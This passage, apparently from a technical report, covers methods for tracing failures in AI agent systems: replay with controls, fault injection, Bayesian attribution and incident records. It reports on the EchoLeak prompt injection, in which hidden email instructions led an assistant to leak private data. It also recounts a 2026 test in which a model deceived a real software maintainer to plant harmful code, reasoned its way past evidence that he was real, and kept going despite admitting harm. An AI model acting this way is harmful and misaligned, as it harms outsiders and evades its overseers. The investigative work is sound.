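If the engineers suspect that the jacket refund went wrong because the planner's query left out the sale, they first restore the run to the moment before the planner wrote the query. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) divides what has to be restored into three parts. The *environment* is what the agent acts on, such as the order database and the search index. The *process* is the internal state of the running software, including its source of random numbers. The *history* is the model's input, such as the customer's message and the results of earlier steps.

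The engineers then replace the recorded query with one that mentions the sale. They run retrieval again with the new query and let the agent redo all its later decisions. Editing the old log would not be enough. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that, for agents that search in several rounds, an edited log can't show whether the agent would have passed an error on or recovered from it.

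Finally, the engineers repeat the continuation many times with the edited query and, as a control, many times with the original. Canale and Soulis (2026) call this control a placebo in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark that tests how well models can repair failed runs in a simulated retailer's back office. Before applying a repair, their software re-executes every earlier action and checks that each result matches the record byte for byte.

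When an edit fixes the run, the edited component may not be the one at fault. If the engineers kept the bad query but swapped in the page with the 30-day rule, the agent would also refuse the refund, even though retrieval had answered its query correctly. Canale and Soulis describe a similar case in which an agent skips the policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40. A correction at either step can save the run, and both count under their score because it measures whether a repair works. To find the cause, engineers should replace a component's output only with what that component should have produced from the input it received. By that rule, retrieval's output in the jacket refund needs no correction.

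### Why one successful rerun proves little

Language models choose their words partly at random, so an agent that failed once may succeed on the next attempt without any help. Canale and Soulis restored 62 failed runs at randomly chosen steps and repeated the agent's own action. The agent succeeded in 27.7% of these continuations, even though the study included only stable failures, meaning those in which the agent succeeded at most one time in five when replayed unchanged from its first irreversible action.

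Other agents recover less often. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) collected 536 failures of multi-agent systems on web tasks. Restarting the task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9% of them within three attempts. Engineers therefore need a control for each failure and can't use a recovery rate from another system.

Some methods count a single successful re-run as proof that a step caused the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) scores a step as responsible if any one of several proposed corrections leads to success. If the agent had a 27.7% chance of succeeding anyway, trying five useless corrections would wrongly implicate a step 80% of the time.

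Suppose the agent correctly refuses the jacket refund in 16 of 20 continuations with the corrected query and in 4 of 20 with the original. The difference is 60 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 29 to 77. The table shows how the interval changes with the number of continuations.

| Continuations of each kind | Successes with the edit | Successes without it | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
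| 5 | 4 | 1 | 60 points | 0 to 83 |
| 20 | 16 | 4 | 60 points | 29 to 77 |
| 80 | 64 | 16 | 60 points | 46 to 70 |

Five continuations of each kind are too few to tell whether the correction had any effect. Twenty are enough to detect an effect this large, but not to estimate its size precisely.

The control can also show that a correction did harm. In one *ReplayRCA* task, the agent failed because it sent a customer an incomplete email. Seven of the 13 models tested each wrote a replacement email that led to success in all five continuations, compared with one of five for the original. Another model changed the refund issued just before the email. None of its five continuations succeeded, although three of five had succeeded with the original refund.

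### DoVer, REFLECT and Causal Agent Replay

*DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), *REFLECT* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) all use replay to find causes. They differ in what they change, how they return to the suspected step and what evidence supports them.

| Method | What it changes | How it returns to the step | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoVer | The coordinating agent's plan or instructions | Loads a checkpoint saved during the run | How often edits rescued failed runs on web, research and maths tasks |
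| REFLECT | The conversation, by adding a repair message | Resumes from the recorded conversation | Accuracy on four benchmarks for locating errors |
| Causal Agent Replay | An action, a tool result, the history or the model | Keeps the recorded actions before the step | Two artificial models with known causes |

DoVer runs each edit three times and counts the suspected cause as validated if at least two runs succeed. If at least two runs carry out the edit but the agent still makes little progress, it counts the cause as refuted. Across 234 edits to runs of Magentic-One, it validated 49 suspected causes, partly validated 16 and refuted 46. The other 123 were inconclusive, often because an agent could not follow the new instruction. One edit told a browsing agent to jump to the bottom of a page, but the agent had no tool to do so. After the researchers added a scrolling tool and improved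 the handling of PDF files, DoVer's edits solved three of the inconclusive cases.

The researchers compared DoVer with two methods that have the agent criticise its final answer. Neither rescued any of 26 failures. The researchers did not report unedited continuations from the same checkpoints. If those continuations succeeded 27.7% of the time, an edit with no effect would pass the two-out-of-three test 19% of the time, close to the 21% that DoVer validated. The unedited success rate on these harder tasks may be much lower, but we can't tell without that control.

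REFLECT uses the result of the replay to revise its diagnosis. If correcting the suspected step turns failure into success, that counts as evidence that the step caused the failure. REFLECT located errors more accurately than other methods that used the same model as the auditor. But besides undoing an error, a repair message may also hint at how to solve the task. Canale and Soulis prevent this by allowing only a single replacement action and removing its explanatory text. REFLECT includes controls with a placebo message and with a message at the wrong step, but according to Pakhomov and Nijkamp, it ran these at a slightly more random model setting than the repairs, so the comparison isn't exact. They also note that the paper doesn't explain how REFLECT restores the state of the run.

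Causal Agent Replay can test a step without anyone writing a correction. It has the same model choose its action again and measures how the chance of failure changes. But choosing again at an early step also leads to new choices at every later step, so an irrelevant early step can appear to matter. Shah therefore blames the latest step at which choosing again still clearly changes the outcome. In the shop, that could be the monitor's decision, since a monitor that sometimes catches bad refunds might catch this one on a second try. The blamed step is the last chance to save the run and may come long after the original error.

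For failures that need two errors, Shah uses the Shapley value, which averages how much each step adds to the chance of failure over every order in which the steps could be included. In an artificial example with two equally necessary errors, the method gave them 0.44 and 0.45, and an irrelevant third step about zero. The total was close to the correct 0.91. These tests show that the calculation works when someone already knows the causal structure, but not how well it works on real agents.

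### Restored copies that agreed with one another but not with the original

Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that replay evidence also needs a measurement of how closely the copy matches the original, which none of the three methods reports. Their broader argument is about claims that something in an agent's history, such as a build-up of earlier errors, caused it to fail. Researchers usually make these claims after reading finished runs and labelling each failure, but this can't show whether the errors caused the failure or merely appeared alongside it. A hard task, for example, might produce both the errors and the failure.

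Pakhomov and Nijkamp ask for an experiment that continues the same agent from the same restored state, with a history that differs only in the feature suspected of causing the failure. An experimenter could correct the earlier errors, insert a new one, replace the history with harmless text of the same length, or attribute the same words to a different source. In one experiment they cite, models corrected a wrong claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often when it appeared to come from a user, a tool or stored memory than when it appeared to come from the model's own reasoning. They would also accept a method that only reads logs if someone had validated it on a representative set of replayed failures.

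Their own experiment tested whether a restored copy behaves like the original. They used AgentCE-Bench, a collection of tool-use tasks, and made tool calls fail at random, either 5% or 20% of the time. Instead of a language model, a fixed program that knew the right actions worked through the tasks and retried any call that failed. At 24 points, the researchers saved a snapshot, restored it into five new processes and compared them with the live run, which had continued.

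Every copy contained the same data as its snapshot, and the five copies agreed with one another at all 24 points. Yet they differed from the live run at 9 of the 24 points when 5% of calls failed, and at 20 when 20% failed. The cause was the software's random number generator, which produces a fixed sequence from a starting value called a seed. The live run had already used some of the sequence, but every copy started again from the beginning, so the copies all drew the same numbers as one another and different numbers from the live run. When the researchers also restored the position in the sequence, all the copies matched the live run.

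The final grade never changed, because the program kept retrying until its calls succeeded, so an engineer who compared only the grades would have thought the copies were perfect. The experiment shows that agreement among copies is poor evidence of a faithful restoration. A team should compare its copies with the live run, or with a run rebuilt by repeating all the earlier steps, which matched the live run in this experiment. Because no model was involved, the experiment can't show whether a real agent would have behaved differently after a different tool failure.

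How closely the copy must match depends on the question. To compare success rates, the shop needs restored runs to succeed as often as the live run would have, but their random numbers can differ. To find out exactly what would have happened to one customer, it must reproduce the randomness too, which may be impossible with a model on another company's servers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp repeated four calls to such a model with the same inputs and seed, none reproduced the original output, but all 34 calls to a model they served themselves did. Luan and colleagues found that restoring the recorded steps raised the rate at which the original failure recurred from 68% to 81%, so it still did not recur in about one attempt in five.

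### Tracking the chance of success through a run

Engineers can also use replay before they suspect a particular step. Shen and colleagues used it to measure the agent's chance of success throughout their 47 failed programming runs. They restarted the agent from points 5 or 10 steps apart, running eight continuations from each. Where the success rate dropped by at least 25 percentage points between neighbouring points, they tested the steps in between. They then ran up to 32 continuations on each side of the largest drop. Each failed run needed 331 continuations on average, including about 55 to check answers from language-model judges.

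In one run, the agent succeeded in 9 of 32 continuations started before a file search at step 6 and in none of 32 started after it. The search had turned the agent's attention to the wrong part of the code. Across the 47 runs, the largest drop in success rate came a median of 28% of the way through, and in 35 of them it came no later than the agent's first edit to the code. The agents usually went wrong while they were still reading and forming a diagnosis. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the largest drop.

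Thirty of the 47 failures were gradual erosion, so the exact location of the largest drop is often uncertain. With 32 continuations, each estimate around a 30-point drop has a standard error of about 8 points. When the researchers simulated their procedure on the measured curves, it found the exact step in just over a quarter of attempts and came within three steps of it in just under half.

Four language-model judges gave 188 answers about the failed runs, and only 7 named the step with the largest measured drop in the chance of success. The researchers also tested 95 labelled steps and found no drop at 64 of them.

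The judges may have been right about some of the 64, because the method compares each action with what the agent usually does. Suppose the shop's planner leaves out the sale 95% of the time, and the agent refuses the refund only when the planner includes it. The chance of success is 5% before the planner writes the query and zero once it leaves out the sale. The drop is only five points, although correcting the query would almost always make the run succeed. Success curves reveal unusual mistakes more easily than habitual ones, which cause many of the failures engineers most want to prevent.

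For the same reason, the method provides little information about tasks the agent never solves. Shen and colleagues ran 150 tasks eight times each and chose failures only from the 21 tasks that the agent solved between two and six times. The 28 tasks it never solved accounted for more than half of all failed runs. *Before the Fall* tested agents on calendar, refund, email and inventory tasks and met similar limits. Of 25 natural failures, replay found a point of failure partway through 13, while 5 were unrecoverable from the start and 7 gave unstable results. The paper recommends reporting that uncertainty instead of assigning every failure a single cause.

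### When replay can settle a masked failure

Most masked failures don't leave a complete enough record to replay. DoVer could not replay the published Who&When logs because the agents' messages alone were not enough to restore the runs, so it had to run the agents again and collect new failures. The shop has the same problem with its 60 {P,R} failures, for which it saved neither the queries nor the documents. It can submit those requests again, but the planner may write different queries, so a new run wouldn't show what happened in the old one.

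Replay is more useful when the record is complete but engineers still disagree about the cause. For example, they might see that a query was vague but not know whether a clearer one would have found the right page. Even then, some runs can't be restored. Shen and colleagues could reconstruct only 70 of 94 runs, because the others printed values that changed each time.

The computing needed for re-runs limits how many failures a team can examine. If the shop ran 20 edited and 20 unedited continuations for each of two suspected causes, it would need 80 per failure, or 2,400 to audit 30 refunds. That is more than twice the 1,000 runs that produced its original 200 failures, although each continuation covers only part of a run. Success curves, at 331 continuations per failure, would take about 9,900 for the same audit. Canale and Soulis tested only small models as agents and estimated that frontier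 models would need 10 to 100 times as much computing power per intervention.

A replay also must not pay the customer again, so the shop would need a copy of its order database and a simulated payment service that returns realistic confirmations. Luan and colleagues require a team to reset, isolate or restore anything outside the agent that affects the run. Recorded tool results can replace outside services up to the edit, but after that the agent may make a call that the record doesn't cover. Restoration can also fail without an error message. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored the database files of another test environment, AppWorld, the software kept using data already in memory, and only a check of the restored state revealed the problem.

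If the provider has since replaced the model version that issued the refund, a replay shows how the new version behaves, not the old one. Continuing the run without edits can reveal some of these changes. If the new model refuses the refund in every unedited run, the shop learns that the failure no longer occurs, but not which component caused it. A team that runs a model with downloadable weights can avoid this problem by keeping the old version.

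An edit can also put the agent in a situation it would never meet in a real run. Suppose a faulty step has already marked the order as approved for a refund. If the engineers correct the history but leave the database alone, the agent sees a refusal in the history and an approval in the database. Its response to that contradiction provides little evidence about the original failure. The engineers should restore the run to a point before the approval, or correct the history and the database together.

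Replay may settle some kinds of fault more easily than others. DoVer edits only the coordinating agent's messages, so it can correct a bad plan but can't give another agent an ability it lacks. If the shop audited with a similar method, more retrieval faults than planner faults could stay unresolved, and dropping the unresolved cases would inflate the planner's share of faults.

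## Investigating a single incident

The shop can't replay most of its masked failures, so if a customer asks what went wrong with her refund, the engineers have only the failure shares estimated from all 200 failures and the records of her run. They can combine the two using Bayes' rule.

### From group shares to one refund

For a {P,R} failure, the symmetric estimate gives *prior odds* of two to one that the planner was at fault. These are the odds before the engineers look at anything specific to this customer's run.

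Now suppose the search engine's maintenance log shows that it rebuilt its index a few hours before the refund. The engineers check how often this happened in the failures they could diagnose exactly. The index had changed within the previous day in 8 of the 20 retrieval faults and 4 of the 40 planner faults, or 40% against 10%. A recent rebuild is therefore four times as likely when retrieval is at fault, and the odds become

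(planner : retrieval) = 2/1 × 10%/40% = 1/2

The probability that the planner caused this failure drops from 67% to 33%, and retrieval becomes the main suspect.

The factor of four is uncertain because it rests on only 12 failures that followed a rebuild. Its 95% interval runs from about 1.4 to 12, so the planner's probability could be from 15% to 59%. The exact diagnoses may also be a poor guide to the masked failures. Engineers traced those 20 faults to retrieval because the search returned nothing, whereas a masked retrieval fault is more likely to be a badly ranked page. Rebuilding an index might cause one of these problems more often than the other.

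The prior odds matter just as much. If the shop had done the audit of 30 refunds described earlier, it would start from odds of one to two, and the same rebuild would lower the planner's probability to 11%.

Engineers also have to avoid counting the same clue twice. Suppose the search engine's relevance scores were unusually low that day, and low scores are also four times as likely with a retrieval fault as with a planner fault. Multiplying the odds of a retrieval fault by four again would lower the probability of a planner fault from 33% to 11%. But if the rebuild caused the low scores, they add little to what the engineers already knew, and the probability should stay near 33%.

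Even a clue this strong changes few attributions. At these rates, 12 of the 60 {P,R} failures would follow a rebuild, and retrieval would have caused 8 of them and the planner 4. If the engineers blamed retrieval for those 12 and the planner for the other 48, they could expect to be right 44 times, compared with 40 if they always blamed the planner.

Basu (2009), in *Inference About the Masking Probabilities in the Competing Risks Model*, examined a model in which the chance of masking can depend on the true cause. In a limited study, the model's predictions of the causes of masked failures were "less than desirable". Even a correct model can predict poorly, because engineers who choose a cause favored two to one will still be wrong a third of the time.

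The prior also depends on which failures the engineers treat as similar. The odds might be two to one across all refunds but one to one for refunds on sale items. An engineer who picks the comparison group after reading the log can justify almost any prior. An incident unlike any before it has no comparison group, so failure shares are not useful for investigating it.

### Why the component went wrong

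Even if the engineers knew that the planner was at fault, they would still need to find out why it left out the sale. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) adapts methods that investigators in fields such as aviation use to trace an accident through a chain of causes. Its framework has three classes of cause, shown here with possible examples from the jacket refund.

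| Class | What it covers | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, and the code around the model | The planner's instructions don't tell it to mention discounts in a query |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available during the run | The customer mentions the sale only in passing |
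| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in observing, understanding, deciding or acting | The planner overlooks the word "sale" |

All three examples could be true of the same refund, and each suggests a different repair. Unlike the members of a candidate set, the classes are therefore not competing explanations. Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive error" for a flaw in an agent's observable behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

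Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. An email containing hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal private data. The public record doesn't show whether Copilot mistook the instructions for a request from its user or recognized that they weren't and followed them anyway. The two explanations require different fixes, and Ezell and colleagues say investigators would need the model's reasoning and the intermediate prompts to tell which is correct.

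They want developers to keep three kinds of information:

- **Activity logs** hold every input and output of the model and of the other components, with the model's reasoning and the time of each step.
- **System records** identify the exact version and settings, including random seeds, and list what changed in each update. For serious incidents, investigators may also need access to the model and the surrounding code to reconstruct the run.
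- **Tool records** cover what the agent asked each tool to do, what came back, any errors, and the tool's state before, during and after the interaction.

Developers could remove personal data from the incident report and keep the full logs for investigators who ask for them. Ezell and colleagues suggest a standard storage period, with longer periods for agents that do riskier work, such as making purchases from users' accounts. The shop would need one of the longer periods because it accepts returns for up to 60 days. If it deleted logs after 30 days, the record of a purchase or an earlier conversation could be gone before anyone questioned the refund.

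The framework helps investigators list hypotheses and find the records that bear on them. It has no method for weighing two hypotheses that fit the same records, so investigators still need an experiment or a calculation like the one above.

### Faults between components

Some failures are hard to assign to a component even with good records. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a system that retrieved documents and wrote answers from them. Rebuilding its index changed how the system scaled the numerical representations of its documents, and 40% of the top results became irrelevant. Answer quality fell from 0.82 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Nobody noticed for 11 days, because retrieval still returned documents, the model still wrote fluent text, and every component passed its health checks.

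Those checks measured speed, errors and whether each component was running, but not whether the retrieved documents suited the question. Passing the health check therefore did not rule out retrieval as a possible cause.

Paul and Nandy classified 150 incidents, 97 from open-source projects and 53 from companies, into 23 types of failure. They grouped the types by the boundary between components where the trouble began.

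| Category | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | 38 | 25.3% |
| Generation of text | 31 | 20.7% |
| Tools | 29 | 19.3% |
| Orchestration (coordinating the steps) | 28 | 18.7% |
| Integration (passing data between components) | 24 | 16.0% |

In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong output that passed its health checks. Teams took an average of 4.2 days to detect these silent failures, compared with 12 minutes for crashes.

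One company's scheduled job rebuilt the index with a new model for representing documents but kept the old model for queries. Either model would have worked if the company had used it for both. Restoring the old index or updating the query model would have fixed the problem, so the but-for test doesn't single out either part. Engineers could record the mismatch as a cause of its own, as the shop can with "planner and retrieval together". They could also count the indexing job as a component and place the fault there, so whether a fault lies between components depends partly on where engineers draw the boundaries.

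In that incident, the average similarity between queries and retrieved documents fell from 0.78 to 0.41. In separate experiments, Paul and Nandy required an average similarity of at least 0.62 before retrieved documents could pass to the text generator. A similar check would have caught the mismatch if the company had used a comparable scale. A record of what passed between two components can be more useful to an investigator than either component's health report.

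The percentages in the table would make poor prior odds for a masked failure, because Paul and Nandy included only incidents with a documented root cause. Their sample therefore leaves out the cases investigators could not solve. Estimating the shop's failure shares from its exact diagnoses alone has the same problem.

A documented cause can also be wrong. In one incident, a system dropped 23% of its results, supposedly because a threshold of 0.85 became 0.85000000000000001 as it passed between Python and TypeScript and then failed a test for exact equality. But both languages normally store these two values as the same number. The test would have failed only if it compared them as text or used another number format, so the recorded explanation is at least incomplete.

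### The UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a much fuller record when one of its own tests went wrong. In July 2026, it gave models a hacking exercise, and some of them acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs and found such actions in 10. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of the 10 involved Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in all.

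In the most serious run, Mythos 5 used deception to try to get harmful code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the exercise. The attempt failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

The investigators named causes in both the test environment and the model. UK AISI's *Incident Report* says the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off, partly to learn whether people could misuse them. AISI acknowledged that these choices helped make the behaviour possible. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes this incident and some of the company's own to a failure of operational security and two faults in the models: "motivated reasoning", in which a model reaches the conclusion that lets it carry on with its task, and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow goal.

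*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested some of the possible causes by replaying part of the run. Long runs exceed what a model can read at once, so the software periodically replaces the earlier log with a summary. In this run, the summary misleadingly described real people as part of a simulation. The researchers restored the run to just before Mythos 5 submitted the code, neutralized that wording, and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider and the internet was real. A simulator without internet access then supplied the results of the model's actions.

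With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack or prepared to do so in all 25 runs. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25. The misleading summary was therefore not necessary for the attack to continue. An explicit prohibition would probably have stopped the attack, but might not have.

These replays start late in the run, after Mythos 5 had chosen its target and prepared the code. They test what could have stopped the attack at that point but don't explain why the model chose that course.

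The researchers also put other models in the same situation, and six of the seven they compared, including Mythos 5, often continued. In a separate set of 100 simulated exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 32% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and none for Anthropic's Opus 5.5. The choice of model therefore matters, but the behaviour is not unique to one model.

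| Possible cause | How investigators examined it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open internet access | No experiment needed | Without it, the model could not have reached the maintainer |
| Safeguards switched off | They stayed off in every replay | Open |
| Misleading summary | Neutral wording and up to 16 corrections | The attack continued |
| No explicit prohibition | Added to the corrected summary | The attack continued in 3 of 25 runs |
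| Motivated reasoning | Analysis of the model's reasoning and answers | Likely, but not isolated by an experiment |
| Training | Not tested by replay | Open |

Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument that Mythos 5 made about whether the maintainer was real. All 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which suggests motivated reasoning. For example, the model treated signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools as evidence of a staged target, although many real programmers use them. The researchers suspect that training favoured reasoning that allowed a model to finish its task, but they didn't have enough information about the training to test this. Anthropic examined the model's training after a separate incident involving Mythos 5 and could not identify a single root cause of the biased reasoning.

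It is also unclear why Anthropic's newer models did better. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether the reason is better training or greater awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues could not separate the two explanations because they found that the newer models recognised the exercises as alignment tests far more often.

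The investigation gives others a reason to distrust an agent's account of itself. After about four corrections to the summary, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked separately, that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise, but it continued the attack anyway. Reasoning logs can also mislead. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably have missed the model's behaviour in another incident because the reasoning made the actions look justified. Investigators therefore need the actions and tool results alongside the reasoning.

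AISI made repairs before it had a complete explanation. According to UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), test environments must prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected. The environment and the model both had to fail, like the monitor and the upstream components in the refund agent, so fixing either the environment or the model could have protected the maintainer.

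### What an incident report should contain

A useful report on a masked failure shows readers what the evidence does and doesn't establish, and later investigators can reuse it. The shop's report on the customer's refund could contain these entries.

| Entry | The customer's refund |
|---|---|
| Candidate set | Planner or retrieval, or both together |
| How the engineers formed it | They started with the planner, retrieval and the tool call, and used only the records that the shop keeps for every run at this logging level |
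| Suspects ruled out, and by what test | The tool call, because the logged order number and purchase date match the customer's receipt |
| What the shop did not log | The search query and the page that retrieval returned; the query might settle the matter |
| Probability and its basis | 33% for the planner, from prior odds of two to one and the index rebuild, with a range of 15% to 59% |
| Missed checks | The monitor approved the refund |

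The engineers need to record how they formed the set of suspects, including whether they fixed the depth of the investigation in advance, because the symmetry assumption depends on it. They should also record the test that ruled out each suspect, since a tool call that returned no error may still have fetched the wrong date. If they used replay, they should report how many edited and unedited continuations they ran and how closely the restored run matched the original.

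A list of what the shop didn't log helps readers distinguish a component that investigators ruled out from one that nobody could examine. Engineers can also use the list to decide what to log next time.

Investigators should report the probability alongside the candidate set, never in place of it. Suppose the engineers wrote only "planner" in all 60 {P,R} reports because the planner was the more likely cause. A later analyst would count 100 exact diagnoses for the planner, 20 for retrieval and 40 for the tool call, and would estimate the planner's share at 62.5% instead of 50%. Without any new evidence, the next investigator would start with odds of five to one, instead of two to one, that the planner was at fault rather than retrieval.

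### What reporting laws require

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 both allow for uncertainty about an incident's cause. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, the provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. That link concerns the system as a whole, so the provider can report before it knows which component failed. The first report may be incomplete, but the provider must then investigate. It must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes before it has informed the authorities.

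The Act also requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. Ezell and colleagues quote a 2025 draft of the accompanying code of practice, under which a report would include a root cause analysis and the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". A report that lists the remaining candidate causes and the missing records would fit that wording.

California's SB 53, as signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. The law does not require the report to give a cause.

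Neither law is likely to cover a wrongly paid refund, so the shop would have to set its own standard for investigating one.

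## Designing evaluations that can tell components apart

When the shop investigates a real refund, it can use only what was logged. In an evaluation, its engineers choose what goes wrong and what to record, so they can measure what they had to assume when working from the field log, starting with how often each component's faults end up in each candidate set.

### Injecting faults to measure masking

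*Error injection* means deliberately causing a known fault in a known component. The engineers could delete the word "sale" from a query to create a planner fault, put an outdated page at the top of the results to create a retrieval fault, or return the date of another order to create a tool-call fault. The experiments in *When Agentic Executions Fail* inject faults through software placed between the agent and its tools, models and safety checks, so the agent's code stays the same.

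Suppose the engineers inject faults until each component has caused 150 failures. Colleagues who don't know which fault was injected then diagnose every failure from the shop's usual logs.

| Component with the fault | {P} | {R} | {T} | {P,R} | {P,R,T} | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 80 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 30 | 150 |
| Retrieval | 0 | 40 | 0 | 80 | 30 | 150 |
| Tool call | 0 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 30 | 150 |

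Dividing each row by 150 gives the masking probabilities. A planner fault appears as {P,R} about 27% of the time and a retrieval fault about 53% of the time, so symmetry fails for that set by a factor of two. Symmetry holds for {P,R,T}, which accounts for 20% of each component's failures.

The engineers can now work backwards from the 200 field failures. The exact diagnoses give three equations:

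- 80/150 × planner failures = 40, so the planner caused 75.
- 40/150 × retrieval failures = 20, so retrieval caused 75.
- 120/150 × tool-call failures = 40, so the tool call caused 50.

The engineers can check these counts against the masked sets. The planner's 75 failures should produce 20 {P,R} entries and retrieval's 75 should produce 40, which matches the 60 in the log. The 40 failures with {P,R,T} are the expected 20% of 200. The shares are therefore 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%, the same as in the random audit of 30 refunds. Real counts would not match so closely, so the engineers would use maximum likelihood to find the best-fitting shares.

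The 95% margins are about ±11 percentage points for the planner and retrieval and ±7 for the tool call. Most of this uncertainty comes from the field log, so even with unlimited injected faults, the planner's margin would still be almost ±10 points.

Getting 150 failures per component takes more than 150 injections, because many injected faults don't make a run fail. In *VERSE*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) injected 3,868 faults of fifteen kinds into 297 successful programming runs, and only 35.7% of the injections made the run fail. At that rate, the shop would need about 1,260 injections to get its 450 failures. The rate ranged from 0.4% when they cut off part of the agent's context to 99.2% when they duplicated a loop of retries.

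The same study shows how injection can test whether candidate sets contain the true cause. A language model diagnosed 1,354 of the failures and listed an average of 2.9 fault classes for each. The list included the true class 98.7% of the time, while the model's first choice was right 62.0% of the time.

### The same correction for causes of death

Public health researchers use this correction where doctors certify few deaths. Interviewers ask relatives about the symptoms of the person who died, a method called verbal autopsy, and researchers estimate from the answers how many people died of each cause. King and Lu (2008), in *Verbal Autopsy Methods with Multiple Causes of Death*, use the relationship

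P(S) = P(S|D) × P(D)

where P(S) lists how common each combination of symptoms is in the population, P(D) lists the share of deaths from each cause, and P(S|D) is a table of how often each cause produces each combination. Hospital deaths with known causes supply the table. Interviews in the community supply P(S), and the researchers solve for P(D). For the shop, the symptoms are candidate sets and the hospital is the injection experiment.

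The method assumes that a cause produces the same symptoms in the hospital and the community. It does not assume that a symptom has the same likely cause in both places, which is usually false because the mix of causes differs. The same distinction applies to the shop. If its engineers had injected twice as many planner faults, the planner would have caused half of the {P,R} entries in the experiment instead of a third, even with the same agent and logging. The masking probabilities would not have changed, so the engineers should apply those to the field.

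King and Lu tested the method in Tanzania by using 1,261 hospital deaths to estimate the causes of 282 community deaths that doctors had also certified. For almost all of the 13 causes, the difference between the estimate and the certified share was within the margin of error, though the margins were wide because there were only 282 deaths.

In *Validation of the Symptom Pattern Method for Analyzing Verbal Autopsy Data*, Murray, Lopez and colleagues (2007) advise collecting about equal numbers of deaths from each important cause rather than a random sample, because a random sample would include too few deaths from the rarer causes to measure their symptoms well. Injecting 150 faults per component follows the same advice.

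Their study also shows that results can mislead when test records are better than those available in the field. Physicians who read the interviews named the correct cause in 69% of cases when relatives' recollections of medical records were included, but in only 38% without them. The shop will likewise underestimate masking if it runs its injection experiment in a test environment with fuller logs than its live system has.

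The correction can change the results substantially. *VA-Calibration* (Pramanik, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which an algorithm attributed 34 of 190 newborn deaths in an Ethiopian study to pneumonia and 31 to complications during birth. The correction changed these estimates to 53 and 12. The software leaves a category uncorrected if the algorithm assigns it at nearly the same rate whatever the true cause, because such a category carries little information about the cause. The shop's {P,R,T} entries are one such category.

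### When injected faults leave different marks

The weak point is the assumption that faults look the same in both settings. King and Lu note that hospitals may keep patients alive long enough to develop symptoms they would not have had at home. Pramanik and colleagues can't verify the assumption directly, because nobody knows the true causes of the community deaths. *Modeling Structure and Country-specific Heterogeneity in Misclassification Matrices* (2023) reports that error rates also vary between countries, which undermines using one table for all of them.

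For agents, masking can depend on which model the agent uses. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) had a tool falsely report that it had changed a flight reservation. GPT-5.6 Luna reread the reservation before relying on the change in all 29 of its runs, so its logs contained the contradiction. DeepSeek V4 Pro's logs contained no such evidence in any of its 30 runs. An engineer could trace the fault to the tool from Luna's logs but might not be able to from DeepSeek's. Removing a cue that prompted agents to check reduced rereading from 61 to 18 of 115 runs, so even a change to the instructions could make old masking probabilities out of date.

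Fault injection also uses an unrepresentative set of runs. He et al. injected faults only into tasks that the same agent had already solved without them. This ensures that the injected fault explains the failure, but it excludes the hard requests on which agents fail naturally.

The mix of faults matters too, because a component's masking probability is an average over all the ways it can fail. If most natural retrieval faults are badly ranked pages, an experiment that injects mostly empty results will make retrieval look easy to diagnose. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) acknowledges a similar bias in its own data, where a language model chose which faults suited each run. Natural errors tend to occur early in a run, so Feng and colleagues resampled their injected errors to match.

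Engineers can sometimes use the field log to detect injected faults that don't resemble real ones. Suppose the shop had injected only obvious retrieval faults, and 80 appeared as {R}, 40 as {P,R} and 30 as {P,R,T}. The engineers would then estimate shares of 50%, 25% and 25%. With those shares, they would expect only 40 {P,R} entries in the field log, which contains 60. A gap that large would occur by chance about two times in a thousand, so the engineers should suspect that their injected faults are unrepresentative.

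A good fit is weaker evidence because the symmetric estimate also matches all five field counts. An experiment that wrongly made masking look symmetric would therefore pass this check. Only failures with known natural causes could expose the mistake.

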